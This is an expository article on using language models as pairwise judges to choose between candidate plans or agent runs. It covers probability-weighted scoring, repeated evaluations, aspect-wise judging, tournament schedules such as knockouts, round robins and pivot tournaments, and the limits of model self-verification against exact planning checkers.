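| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 5 | 4.65 |
| Plan B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 5 | 4.40 |

A judge that reports the most likely score gives both plans a 5. But plan A has the higher expected score, because the model assigned more probability to lower scores for plan B.

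In the actual prompt, the model reads the task, one criterion and two complete runs. It analyses both runs and then scores each on a scale with 20 levels. The levels are letters, which makes it possible to read the probability of each one from a single position in the reply. The full formula also averages over several criteria and repeated runs:

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g).

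Here x is the task, τ is the agent's run, c is one of C criteria, and K is the number of repetitions. v_g is the token for level g, and φ(v_g) is the number it stands for. The finer scale makes ties less common, the repetitions reduce random error, and the separate criteria replace one vague question with several precise ones.

Kwok and colleagues then rescale R to run from 0 to 1 and use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference between two runs' scores into a preference. The two plans above have rescaled scores of 0.9125 and 0.85, so the preference for plan A is about 52%. The preference can't exceed 73%, even when one plan scores 1 and the other 0. It is useful for adding up results across many comparisons, but it isn't the chance that the verdict is right.

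#### The database query

One pair of runs shows the effect clearly. In each run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had to speed up a slow query on a database of English words without changing its output. Both runs ended with a faster query that had apparently passed a check.

In the correct run, the agent waited about five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared its output with the new query's. In the other run, the agent stopped the original query twice before it finished, then ran it on a copy of the database with indexes added for speed. This was a poor check because the query returns only 500 rows, and indexes can change the order of tied rows and therefore which ones are returned. The agent never compared the two queries on the real database, and the new query failed the benchmark's hidden test.

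Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably noticed the problem in its written analysis, but treated it as minor, calling the sound run "slightly cleaner", for example. Kwok and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times with each scoring method:

| Scoring method | Correct run ahead | Tied | Incorrect run ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scores, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

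Breaking the 88 ties with a coin flip would have put the correct run ahead 56 times on average, so the expected scores did contain useful information. But they also produced wrong verdicts, whereas the whole-score judge had produced none. Comparing expected scores almost always produces a winner, even when the model can barely distinguish the runs. Treating very small differences as ties could restore some caution.

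#### When the probabilities are unhelpful or hidden

The method depends on the model's probabilities being meaningful. On ten benchmarks, Girrbach and colleagues compared probability-weighted scores with ordinary scores from 1 to 10 whose ties were broken at random. Weighting raised average accuracy from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 78% to 82% for Selene-1, a model trained as a judge. It lowered accuracy from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. Prometheus, another trained judge, didn't follow the weighted-scoring prompt. Girrbach and colleagues scored one response at a time, so the exact figures may not carry over to pairs, but the results for Qwen3 and Prometheus are a good reason to test a model on cases with known answers before relying on it.

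Other models don't reveal their probabilities. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, return only the text. Kwok and colleagues get around this in two stages:

1. GPT-5.5 reads both runs and writes an analysis, followed by whole-number scores from 1 to 10.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the task, both runs and that analysis, and the program calculates expected scores from Gemini's probabilities.

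With one evaluation per pair, the two-stage method gave the correct run the higher score 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores. However, GPT-5.5's scores tied on another 10.9% of pairs, and Kwok and colleagues count a tie as a failure. Breaking those ties by coin toss would raise GPT-5.5's result to about 80.4%, slightly above the two-stage method. With 16 evaluations per pair, GPT-5.5 with coin tosses would again be slightly ahead, at about 81.6% compared with 81.2%.

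The two-stage method improves on Gemini alone, which reached 74.7% with one evaluation, so GPT-5.5's analysis evidently helped. For a single choice between two plans, though, someone who already has access to the stronger model could use its whole scores, break ties at random, and skip the second stage.

### Random variation between runs

An expected score is always the same for the same text, but the model writes a different analysis each time before it scores. This is how the same model, with the same prompt, could put the correct database run ahead 77 times and behind 23 times.

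Repeating the comparison and averaging the scores reduces this kind of error. If each evaluation has variance σ² and the errors are independent, the average of K evaluations has variance σ²/K. Sixteen evaluations would then cut the typical random error to a quarter. On the Terminal-Bench pairs, going from one evaluation to 16 raised the accuracy of Kwok and colleagues' method from 74.7% to 77.5%. On pairs of robot videos, where the judge decided which robot had made more progress, eight evaluations raised accuracy from 81.5% to 87.4%, after which it levelled off.

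Sixteen times the work gained only 2.8 points because averaging does not correct errors the model makes every time. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of plans. It is right 85% of the time on 80 of them, but only 35% of the time on the other 20, where it misunderstands something about the task. With one evaluation per pair, it gets 68 + 7 = 75 pairs right on average. With a majority vote over a very large number of evaluations, it gets all 80 of the easier pairs right and all 20 of the harder ones wrong. Repetition therefore raises overall accuracy to 80% at most, and it makes the judge less accurate on the harder pairs.

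The same limit appears in the formula for variance. If the errors of any two evaluations have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K).

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between evaluations, averaging sixteen of them leaves 53% of the variance of a single evaluation, and averaging more can't bring it below 50%. Averaging also doesn't reduce any error that shifts every evaluation in the same direction.

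Repetition also helps whole-number judges by breaking ties. Averaging 16 evaluations reduced the tie rate on Terminal-Bench from 26.7% to 5.5%. In the database case, the whole-score judge scored the correct run higher 12% of the time and never scored the incorrect one higher. If that pattern held, 16 evaluations would include at least one favoring the correct run 87% of the time, and none favoring the incorrect one. Even so, a single expected score was about as accurate across the Terminal-Bench pairs as 16 averaged whole scores, so reading the probabilities takes much less computation where it is possible.

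Repeated evaluations should also cover both orders equally. Eight evaluations in one order would reduce random error but not position bias, while four in each order address both. If the first few evaluations agree strongly in both orders, more are unlikely to change the result, so it makes sense to run more only when they don't. Kwok and colleagues suggest using the model's uncertainty to set the number of evaluations, but leave this for future work.

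### Vague criteria

A model's choice of the "better" plan depends on how it interprets "better." Zarei and colleagues asked their judges about overall quality, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When they limited every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure dropped to 57%. The 74% isn't all bias, since a longer summary may contain more useful facts, but the drop suggests that length itself accounted for much of the preference.

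Plans can't all be forced to the same length, because an unnecessary action is a real fault and a missing one can be fatal. The remedy has to lie in the question. Guan and Du's method, Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments, replaces the broad question with five narrower ones. Each goes to a separate judge with its own prompt. For competition mathematics, the five prompts ask which solution:

- handles units better;
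- is more comprehensive and better explained;
- contains fewer mistakes;
- shows better knowledge of the subject;
- deals better with edge cases.

Guan and Du show each judge the same two solutions twice, once in each order, and the judge answers "A", "B" or "no preference" each time. The solution with more votes wins. A "no preference" answer counts for neither solution, and a coin flip breaks ties. The winner is then compared with another candidate in a knockout tournament.

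One of their examples is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, treating rotations as different. One solution fixes the position of the 7 and finds eight arrangements. The other follows nearly the same reasoning but also multiplies by the seven possible positions, which gives the correct answer of 56. Four judges chose the second solution, and the judge for units had no preference. In another problem, the judge for edge cases accepted a false step, but three others noticed the mistake and outvoted it.

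#### Five questions or one question five times

Asking five judges takes more calls than asking one, so the extra calls might explain any improvement. Guan and Du tested this by asking the general question, without aspects, once or five times per match. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 solutions judged by GPT-5-mini.

| Benchmark | General question, once | General question, five times | Five aspects |
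|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | 66.7% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT, competition mathematics | 28.0% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 10.3% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Chess, finding a legal move | 59.3% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Chess, finding a strong move (in pawns) | 1.31 | 1.52 | 1.98 |

Asking the general question five times instead of once added about 2 points on average across the four benchmarks scored in percentages. Replacing the five copies with questions about five different aspects added almost 9 more. The three methods ranked in the same order on all five benchmarks when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

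The general question worked surprisingly badly for chess. A GPT-5.2 candidate picked at random was a legal move 57.3% of the time, and a knockout using the general question raised that by only 2 percentage points. On strong moves, a random candidate scored 1.38 pawns, slightly better than the knockout winner. Comparing two solutions side by side isn't enough if the judge doesn't know what to look for.

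Guan and Du attribute the difference to correlated errors. When the same question is repeated five times, the answers tend to be wrong together, because a judge that accepts a confident but false argument once will probably accept it again. A judge looking for arithmetic mistakes and one looking at edge cases tend to go wrong for different reasons, so one is more likely to correct the other. If five judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time when they always make the same errors. Real judges fall somewhere in between, and asking them different questions makes their errors more independent.

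Kwok and colleagues found a smaller benefit from separate criteria. Their method scored each agent run on whether it met the specification, whether the output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of errors. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4% on the Terminal-Bench pairs, and all three together gave 78.3%. The benefit may have been smaller because they started from a question that was already specific.

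#### Choosing and weighting the aspects

The names of the aspects matter less than the wording of the prompts. Two of Guan and Du's prompts are labeled as general correctness but hardly ask about it. One asks which solution is "more comprehensive and well-explained", and the other, used for Humanity's Last Exam, asks about "difficulty and sophistication". Both could reward an answer that is long and impressive but wrong. The set as a whole worked, since accuracy rose as Guan and Du added judges. But a prompt for plans should ask about what decides whether a plan succeeds: whether each action is possible, whether the plan reaches the goal, and whether anything is missing.

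Aspects can also help choose between plans that both work. Guan and Du added a sixth judge that favoured concise solutions and gave its vote up to three times the weight of the others. At the highest weight, the chosen AIME solutions were 13% shorter for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% shorter for GPT-5.2. The number of correct answers on the two mathematics benchmarks never fell by more than three. For the blocks, an aspect like this could favour the direct plan over the roundabout one.

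Putting all the criteria into one prompt as a rubric takes fewer model calls than giving each its own prompt, but the order of the rubric can then affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a single fixed order with rankings from a balanced set of orders. For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge it tested, the top candidate differed between the two in 21% to 38% of cases. Shuffling the rubric is a simple precaution, and using separate prompts avoids the problem.

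Voting can fail when one fault is enough to ruin a plan. Suppose three judges compare the illegal block plan with the roundabout one. The judge for legality votes for the roundabout plan, but the judges for brevity and clarity vote for the illegal plan, which is shorter and easier to read. The illegal plan wins two to one, even though the robot can't carry it out. Giving legality more weight would fix this example, but a veto is safer because a plan with a fatal fault should lose no matter how many other judges vote for it.

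## Turning many comparisons into one chosen plan

Each comparison covers one pair of plans, but a pool of eight plans contains 28 pairs and a pool of twenty contains 190. A system therefore needs a schedule for which pairs the model compares and how a program adds up the verdicts.

| Schedule | Comparisons for N plans | 8 plans | 20 plans | Batches for 20 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 190 | 1 |
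| SWAP's random groups | A fixed multiple of N | 8, 16, … | 20, 40, … | 1 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 19 | 5 |
| Swiss rounds | N/2 × log₂ N, with the logarithm rounded up | 12 | 50 | 5 |
| V1 | N to 3N | 8–24 | 20–60 | 2–6 |
| Pivot tournament, three pivots | N + 3(N − 3) + 3, minus repeats | 20–22 | 68–70 | 2 |

A batch is a set of comparisons that can run at the same time because none depends on another's result. One comparison can take several model calls. In Guan and Du's method it takes ten (five aspects, each judged in two orders), so a knockout between eight plans takes 70 calls.

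### Every pair, or a random sample

A round robin compares every plan with every other and picks the one with the most wins. All plans face the same opponents, so the choice of pairings can't favour any of them. The drawback is the number of comparisons, which rises from 45 to 190 when the pool doubles from 10 plans to 20.

To save computation, Xiong and colleagues' SWAP compares candidates within only a random sample of the possible groups, and caps the number of groups at a multiple of the number of candidates. The best candidate in each group gets one point and the others get none. SWAP then ranks the candidates by total points and keeps the top few.

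This is simple, but chance affects the totals. With three unfinished plans and three proposed actions for each, SWAP has nine options to rank. If it drew nine of the 36 possible pairs, each option would have a 7% chance of never appearing and so scoring zero, however good it was. An option that appeared four times and won twice would also tie with one that appeared twice and won both times. Giving every option the same number of comparisons would solve both problems.

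### The risk in a knockout

A knockout pairs the plans at random, and only the winners go on to the next round. Each match eliminates one plan, so finding a winner among N plans takes N − 1 matches. If a round has an odd number of plans, one can skip to the next round.

The danger is that one wrong verdict can eliminate the only plan that works. Suppose one plan out of eight is right, and the judge picks it 85% of the time against any wrong plan. It has to win three matches, so it survives with probability 0.85³, or about 0.61. The odds improve quickly when the pool contains more right plans:

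| Right plans among eight | Random choice is right | Knockout winner is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 61% |
| 2 | 25% | 82% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 91% |
| 4 | 50% | 96% |

If two candidate plans are correct, one can lose and the other can still win the tournament. If the two are compared with each other, one of them is certain to advance.

These figures assume that errors in different matches are independent and that every wrong plan is equally easy to beat. Both assumptions are probably optimistic. A right plan with a confusing description may lose to several opponents for the same reason. Wrong plans that reach later rounds have already won matches, so they're likely to be more convincing than the other wrong plans.

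Losing one match does less harm in a round robin, because a plan can still finish first. Suppose again that one plan in eight is right, and that matches between two wrong plans are coin tosses. The right plan has a 32% chance of winning all seven of its matches and a 40% chance of winning exactly six, which is usually enough to finish first. Those two cases alone give it a 67% chance of being chosen, and it sometimes finishes first with five wins.

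Knockouts are also a poor fit for a search that keeps several options at each step, as SWAP and SymPlanner do. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best of eight plans has a three-in-seven chance of meeting the best one before the final and being eliminated, although the search should keep it.

### When more computation removes the risk

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, proved that a knockout's chance of failure can shrink towards zero. In their version, the model compares each pair K times, and the majority decides the match. The theorem has two conditions, which must hold for the particular task:

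- The model writes a right plan with some probability p_gen greater than zero.
- For every possible pair of one right plan and one wrong plan, a single comparison picks the right one with probability at least p_comp, which is greater than one half.

The chance that the knockout returns a wrong plan is then at most

(1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²).

The first term is the chance that none of the N plans is correct. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct plan is eliminated. It includes the number of rounds, log₂ N rounded up, because a correct plan could lose in any round.

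Suppose 20% of the plans a model writes are right and each comparison is right 70% of the time. With 16 plans and 50 comparisons per match (750 comparisons in total), the failure rate is at most 2.8% + 7.3%, or about 10%. The real failure rate would be closer to 3%, because a majority of 50 such comparisons is almost always right.

A second theorem shows that adding plans is enough, even if K stays fixed. Let p be the chance that a plan in a given round is right, and c the chance that a match between a right plan and a wrong one goes the right way. The winner of a match is right if both plans are right, or if exactly one is and the judge picks it:

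p_next = p² + 2p(1 − p)c = p + (2c − 1)(p − p²).

In a knockout tournament, the chance p that a surviving plan is right rises with every round if the chance c that a comparison picks a right plan over a wrong one is above one half. Suppose p starts at 20% and c is 70%. With 16 plans and one comparison per match, the winner is right 53% of the time. Deciding each match by a majority of five comparisons raises this to 78% and takes 75 comparisons in total. Starting with 64 plans and making one comparison per match gives 72%, which takes 63 comparisons and 48 extra plans.

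Chen and colleagues used four comparisons per match in most of their experiments and broke ties at random. If the comparisons are independent, four are exactly as accurate as three (78.4% in this example), so an odd number is the better choice.

#### Why persistent errors break the theorem

The second condition has to hold for every pair, so an average accuracy of 85% doesn't satisfy it. A judge with that average could be right every time on 85% of pairs and wrong every time on the rest.

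Repeating a comparison and taking the majority vote doesn't help with pairs that the judge usually gets wrong, because more votes make the wrong result more likely. If the wrong plan in such a pair also beats all the others, the right plan can win the tournament only by luck.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues show this limit. They used Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B together on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 45% with one solution to 55% with 64, far below the 100% that the theorem guarantees when its conditions hold. When they reran the knockout on only the questions that seemed to meet those conditions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% before levelling off. Raising the threshold for p_comp brought accuracy closer to 100%.

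Using two models is a partial remedy. If one model compares plans with 70% accuracy on one task and the other is at chance, splitting the comparisons evenly between them gives 60% accuracy, which still meets the condition. On another task, the second model may be the better one. The remedy fails when both models make the same mistake.

#### Averaging over several opponents

Chen and colleagues also analysed a league, in which each plan faces K randomly chosen opponents and the plan with the highest average win rate is chosen. Their theorem for leagues requires that the model sometimes writes a correct plan whose average win rate exceeds every wrong plan's by some margin Δ. Such a plan can lose to one particular opponent every time and still finish first. However, the condition also fails if a wrong plan persuades the judge against nearly every opponent.

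Each theorem covers cases that the other doesn't, and the one for leagues is of little use for small pools. With a margin of 0.2, its upper bound on the failure rate stays above 100% until the pool contains more than 1,600 plans. In practice, leagues work with far fewer plans. With 16 solutions per question, matching each solution against four or five opponents gave about the same accuracy as a full round robin, with 64 to 80 matches instead of 120. Leagues and knockouts had similar accuracy, and neither was consistently ahead.

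### V1: comparing plans that are close together

Random opponents are wasteful once the early results have separated the strong plans from the weak ones. V1, the method by Singh and colleagues, uses those results to choose the next pairs. It works in two phases:

1. **Coverage.** V1 pairs the plans at random, then gives any plan with fewer than two opponents another one, choosing the available plan with the closest score. This continues until every plan has met at least two others.
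2. **Swiss refinement.** V1 sorts the plans by score and works down the list, pairing each with a close neighbour from the next eight places. It then updates the scores and repeats this until the budget runs out.

The second phase is named after Swiss tournaments in chess, which pair players with similar records and eliminate nobody. The reason for pairing similar records comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first plan wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for a 90–10 match.

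V1 also gives clear wins more weight. The model rates both plans from 1 to 10, and the weight of the match is the difference between the ratings divided by 9, with a minimum of 0.1. A plan's score is its weighted win rate:

score = Σ(weight × result) / Σ(weight),

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Suppose a plan wins one match 9–3, loses another 6–7 and ties a third 8–8. Its ordinary win rate is 50%, but its weighted win rate is 82%, because the clear win has six times the weight of the narrow loss. The weighting has a cost: one confident mistake also outweighs several narrow but correct verdicts.

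Singh and colleagues tested how the choice of pairs affects V1's accuracy on 131 programming problems with 16 solutions each. With 48 comparisons per problem, V1 chose a correct solution for 76.3% of problems, compared with 72.5% when it paired solutions at random, a difference of five problems. Extra comparisons helped most on hard problems, where a random solution was correct 40.2% of the time and V1's choice was correct 63.9% of the time. They could add almost nothing on easy problems because a random solution was already correct 99.3% of the time.

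When the goal is to choose a single winner, V1 wastes about half of its second phase ordering the weaker half of the pool, because it pairs neighbours all the way down the list. With a budget of N comparisons for N plans, the second phase barely runs, because giving every plan two opponents already takes N comparisons.

### The pivot tournament

Kwok and colleagues concentrate the later comparisons on the leaders instead. Their method compares all the plans with a few strong ones, called pivots. With 20 plans and three pivots, it works like this:

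1. Arrange the plans in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. This takes 20 comparisons, and every plan appears once in the first position and once in the second.
2. Choose the three plans with the best average results as pivots.
3. Compare the other 17 plans with each pivot, which makes 51 pairs, and the pivots with one another, which makes three more.
4. Skip any pair that already met in the ring. There are four to six of these, so the total is 68 to 70 comparisons instead of the 190 in a round robin.
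5. Average each plan's results and choose the highest.

Each result here is the Bradley–Terry preference from the previous section instead of a win or a loss, so it lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. In this range, the preference is roughly 0.5 plus a quarter of the difference between the two plans' rescaled scores. A plan's final average therefore mostly reflects how far it outscored its opponents, and a narrow win counts for little more than a narrow loss.

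The extra comparisons in a round robin are useful because a plan's score changes with its opponent and because averaging reduces random error. If a plan's score never depended on its opponent, a round robin with these preferences would rank the plans by score.

#### Accuracy for a given budget

Kwok and colleagues tested the schedules on Terminal-Bench V2, with 20 agent runs per task:

| Method | Pairs compared, all tasks | Share of round robin | Accuracy |
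|---|---|---|---|
| Random run | 0 | 0% | 52.6% |
| V1, N comparisons per task | 1,400 | 11% | 64.6% |
| V1, 3N | 4,200 | 32% | 65.6% |
| V1, 7N | 9,800 | 75% | 65.5% |
| Pivot tournament, 1 pivot | 2,570 | 20% | 65.8% |
| Pivot tournament, 3 pivots | 4,723 | 36% | 66.2% |
| Pivot tournament, 9 pivots | 9,630 | 73% | 67.1% |
| Round robin | 13,111 | 100% | 67.4% |

The first few comparisons produce most of the gain. V1 with N comparisons, about a ninth as many as the round robin uses, achieved about four-fifths of the round robin's gain over a random run. Three pivots achieved just over nine-tenths of that gain.

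With three pivots, the pivot tournament scored only 0.6 points higher than V1 with 3N comparisons, or about half a task out of the 89 in the benchmark, and it used somewhat more comparisons. (The pair counts fit about 70 tasks with 20 runs each, so the experiment may have skipped tasks on which every run had the same outcome.) The more interesting difference is that the pivot tournament kept improving with a larger budget, while V1 stopped improving at about 65.8%. This may be because V1's pseudocode prioritizes pairs with close scores over pairs that haven't been compared yet. It can therefore compare the same two plans repeatedly, which gives more weight to any persistent error in judging them.

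#### Two weaknesses in the averaging

The pivot tournament divides each plan's total by its number of comparisons, but doesn't adjust for how strong the plan's opponents were. A pivot is compared with the whole pool, including the weak plans, while the other plans are compared mainly with pivots.

Suppose one plan always scores 0.85, three score 0.80 and sixteen score 0.60. In the ring, the best plan happens to sit between two of the 0.80 plans and averages only 0.51 against them. All three 0.80 plans average more because they have weaker neighbours, so they become the pivots. The best plan then narrowly outscores all three and finishes with an average of 0.51. The pivots finish with 0.54, mostly from beating weak plans, and one of them wins the tournament.

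This exact arrangement occurs in fewer than 2% of random rings, though random errors in the ring could also keep a good plan from becoming a pivot. An easy safeguard is to add any plan that outscores all the pivots to the set of pivots. Another is to fit Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results together, which accounts for the strength of the opponents.

The other weakness is possible position bias. The ring balances the positions, but the pseudocode lists the pivot second in all 51 comparisons between a pivot and another plan. If the prompts follow that order, a judge that favours the second position will favour the pivots. Shuffling the order in this phase as well would prevent that.

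### When preferences go in circles

A schedule that skips some pairs relies on the judge being consistent. If plan A beats B and B beats C, then A should also beat C. If C beats A instead, the three form a cycle and no plan is clearly best. In a knockout between these three, the winner is whichever plan skipped the first round.

Guan and Du checked every group of three solutions in their pools and found that 89% to 98% were free of cycles, depending on the aspect and the model. These rates should be compared with the 75% that a judge picking winners by coin toss would reach, since only two of the eight possible sets of results form a cycle. A pool of eight contains 56 groups of three, so even a rate of 95% leaves about three cycles per pool. These cycles affect the choice only when they involve the leading plans.

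These rates are for each aspect's judge on its own, while the tournament uses the combined vote. Voting can create a cycle even when every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose three judges rank three plans as follows:

- The judge for completeness prefers A to B and B to C.
- The judge for brevity prefers B to C and C to A.
- The judge for safety prefers C to A and A to B.

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This cycle, known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox, is more likely when the aspects conflict, as brevity and completeness often do. A round robin at least reveals the cycle, since each plan has one win, and a program can then apply a rule such as giving priority to completeness.

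### How much the draw and the format matter

Guan and Du also reran their knockouts with five random draws per problem. For GPT-5.2 solutions, accuracy ranged from 36.6% to 40.9% on the HMMT mathematics problems, a difference of four problems out of 93, and from 68.7% to 71.3% on finding a legal chess move. The draw matters little on average because many pools contain several right solutions, so if a bad draw eliminates one, the others remain, but it can still decide the result of a single task with only one right plan.

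The comparison of formats used the same chess task, with eight GPT-5.2 candidates for each of 300 problems. Double elimination removes a candidate only after its second loss.

| Format | Matches per problem | Accuracy | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 0 | 57.3% | 0% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% | 56% |
| Swiss rounds | 12 | 70.3% | 57% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% | 66% |
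| Round robin | 28 | 75.7% | 81% |
| Perfect selector | – | 80.0% | 100% |

The round robin found a legal move on 17 more problems than the knockout and recovered 81% of the gap, compared with 56% for the knockout. Guan and Du's conclusion that a knockout captures most of the available signal therefore seems generous. The judges picked the right candidate in 87.9% of matches between a right and a wrong one, so a better schedule helped considerably even though the judges were fairly accurate.

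The formats that use fewer comparisons are harder to rank. The difference between the knockout and Swiss rounds is smaller than the variation between draws. On the task of finding a strong chess move, the knockout came first of these three formats for GPT-5.2 and last for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For four or five plans, a round robin takes only six or ten comparisons in a single batch, so there's little reason to accept the risks of a knockout. With 20 plans, a pivot tournament with one pivot needs about 37 comparisons and scored within two points of the round robin on Terminal-Bench. One could also run a knockout until four plans remain and then compare all four with one another, though none of these experiments tried this. For 16 plans, this takes 18 comparisons, only three more than a full knockout. If the best plan wrongly lost one match among the last four and the other verdicts were right,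 it would still tie for first unless it lost to the second-best plan.

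## What a comparison can and cannot tell apart

Every schedule depends on the verdicts that go into it, and some verdicts are much easier to get right than others. A prompt that asks which plan is "best" mixes four properties:

| Property | Question | Example with the blocks | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Is each action possible in the state where it comes? | The illegal plan picks up A while C is on it | An exact checker |
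| Progress | Does the plan reach the goal, or at least get closer? | The unfinished plan never puts B on C | An exact checker for reaching the goal, usually a judgment for getting closer |
| Coherence | Do the plan's steps and statements agree with one another? | A plan states that A is clear but never moves C | A careful reading |
| Success | Does the plan work in practice? | The hand drops a block halfway through the direct plan | Carrying it out |

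Legality and progress have exact definitions in classical planning, the branch of AI that works with explicit rules. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write γ for the rule that gives the next state, so that action a_t leads from state s_{t−1} to

s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t).

If an action is impossible in some state, γ is undefined for that state and action. A plan is executable if γ gives a next state for every action, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. The unfinished block plan is executable but not valid, and the illegal plan is neither.

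### Reading a plan and checking it

A language model can judge from text whether a plan's actions are legal, but it has to work out the state before every action, and an early mistake affects everything after it. In experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller models wrote plans for 40 solvable tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels and assigning hospital beds. Impossible actions were by far the most common failure, appearing in 46% to 64% of the plans, depending on the prompting method. Another 2.5% to 9% were executable but missed the goal. These are older models that don't reason at length before they answer, so newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

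Having the same model check its work did little to catch them. In another version of the test, the model acted one step at a time, and a single impossible action ended the run. With a critic, a separate call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, 66% of runs ended this way, compared with 67% without one. The critic read the same history as the acting model and couldn't look up the current state. This is a good reason to put simulated states into a comparison prompt, as SymPlanner does, instead of leaving the judge to work them out.

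In an earlier study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) measured how well GPT-4 checks finished plans. They had it accept or reject proposed solutions one at a time, then compared its answers with those of exact checkers.

| Task | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Block plans | 19% | 15% |
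| Block plans with disguised names | 0.5% | 97% |
| Colouring a graph | 7% | 96% |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 10% | 21% |

The disguised version has the same rules as the ordinary one, but the actions have names like "succumb" instead of "put down". GPT-4's overall accuracy there was 79.6%. Rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%, because 397 of the 500 plans were wrong.

When GPT-4 wrote up to 15 plans for each ordinary block problem and an exact checker accepted any that worked, the system solved 68% of problems. GPT-4 solved 40% with a single plan and 42% with a majority vote over 15 plans. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models. They also come from yes-or-no checks, and a model that rejects nearly every plan might still rank two plans correctly. The results still show that a judge can do well when a problem uses familiar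 names and fail when it has only the rules to rely on.

Long plans may be hard to check even for a model trained to do so. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to check plans longer than any they trained on if the planning problem has a suitable structure, for example if no action ever undoes anything. The guarantee doesn't extend to planning problems in general. It also covers only what transformers can learn in principle, so it doesn't predict how well a particular model will check a ten-step plan.

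Exact checkers are harder to use in practice because somebody has to write down the rules. The checker that Stechly and colleagues used for block plans needs a formal description of the objects, the actions and the goal. If that description is wrong, the checker can accept a plan that fails or reject one that works. A language model can write the description, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of such descriptions on one benchmark had the right meaning, although most had valid syntax.

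Coherence is the property a reader can judge best, because all the evidence is in the text. But it is weak evidence that a plan will succeed, since a plan can follow logically from a false belief. The agent that tested its database query on an altered copy of the database had a coherent procedure, but its query still failed.

Success depends on facts that may not be in the prompt, such as whether the hand's grip is strong enough. A completed run provides more of these facts than a plan does, because it includes the outputs of real commands. Still, the judge that Kwok and colleagues used on Terminal-Bench put the correct run ahead in only 73% to 78% of pairs, depending on the settings. Neither the agent nor the judge sees the tests that the benchmark uses to decide success.

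### How a side-by-side reading exposes a mistake

Comparison works best when two candidates agree on most points and a single difference decides the result. In Guan and Du's problem of arranging the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle, for example, both solutions note that 7 can only have 1 and 2 as neighbours, in either order. Both then find four ways to order 3, 4, 5 and 6 in the remaining places, since 6 can stand next to 3 but not next to 4 or 5. Only one solution then multiplies these 2 × 4 = 8 arrangements by the seven possible positions of the 7.

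Nearly everything in the other solution is right, and 8 would be the correct answer if rotations counted as the same arrangement. A judge that reads this solution alone has to remember a short note in the question saying that rotations count as different. When both solutions are in the prompt, their answers differ by a factor of seven, and the judge only has to decide whether the position of the 7 matters. Guan and Du suggest that a judge might miss the error when reading each solution separately, though the example doesn't test this.

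Candidate plans often share steps. If two ten-step plans differ only from step six onwards, the judge can rank them without checking the first five steps, because any mistake there affects both. This saves effort, but a mistake in the shared steps can easily go unnoticed.

### How often the right candidate wins

Guan and Du counted how often their panel of five judges chose the right candidate over a wrong one. They also sorted the failures by cause, using pools of 16 candidates. A selector can't succeed when the pool contains no right candidate, so I calculated the last column of the table from their figures with those problems excluded.

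| Benchmark | Model writing the candidates | Matches won by the right candidate | Problems with no right candidate | Right candidate available but not chosen | Success when one was available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0.7% | 0% | 100% |
| AIME | GPT-5.2 | 85.6% | 13.3% | 1.3% | 98% |
| HMMT | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 34.4% | 6.5% | 90% |
| HMMT | GPT-5.2 | 82.9% | 57.0% | 1.1% | 98% |
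| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7% | 34.3% | 13.7% | 79% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 72.0% | 12.7% | 55% |
| Legal chess move | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 0.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Legal chess move | GPT-5.2 | 87.9% | 19.0% | 8.7% | 89% |

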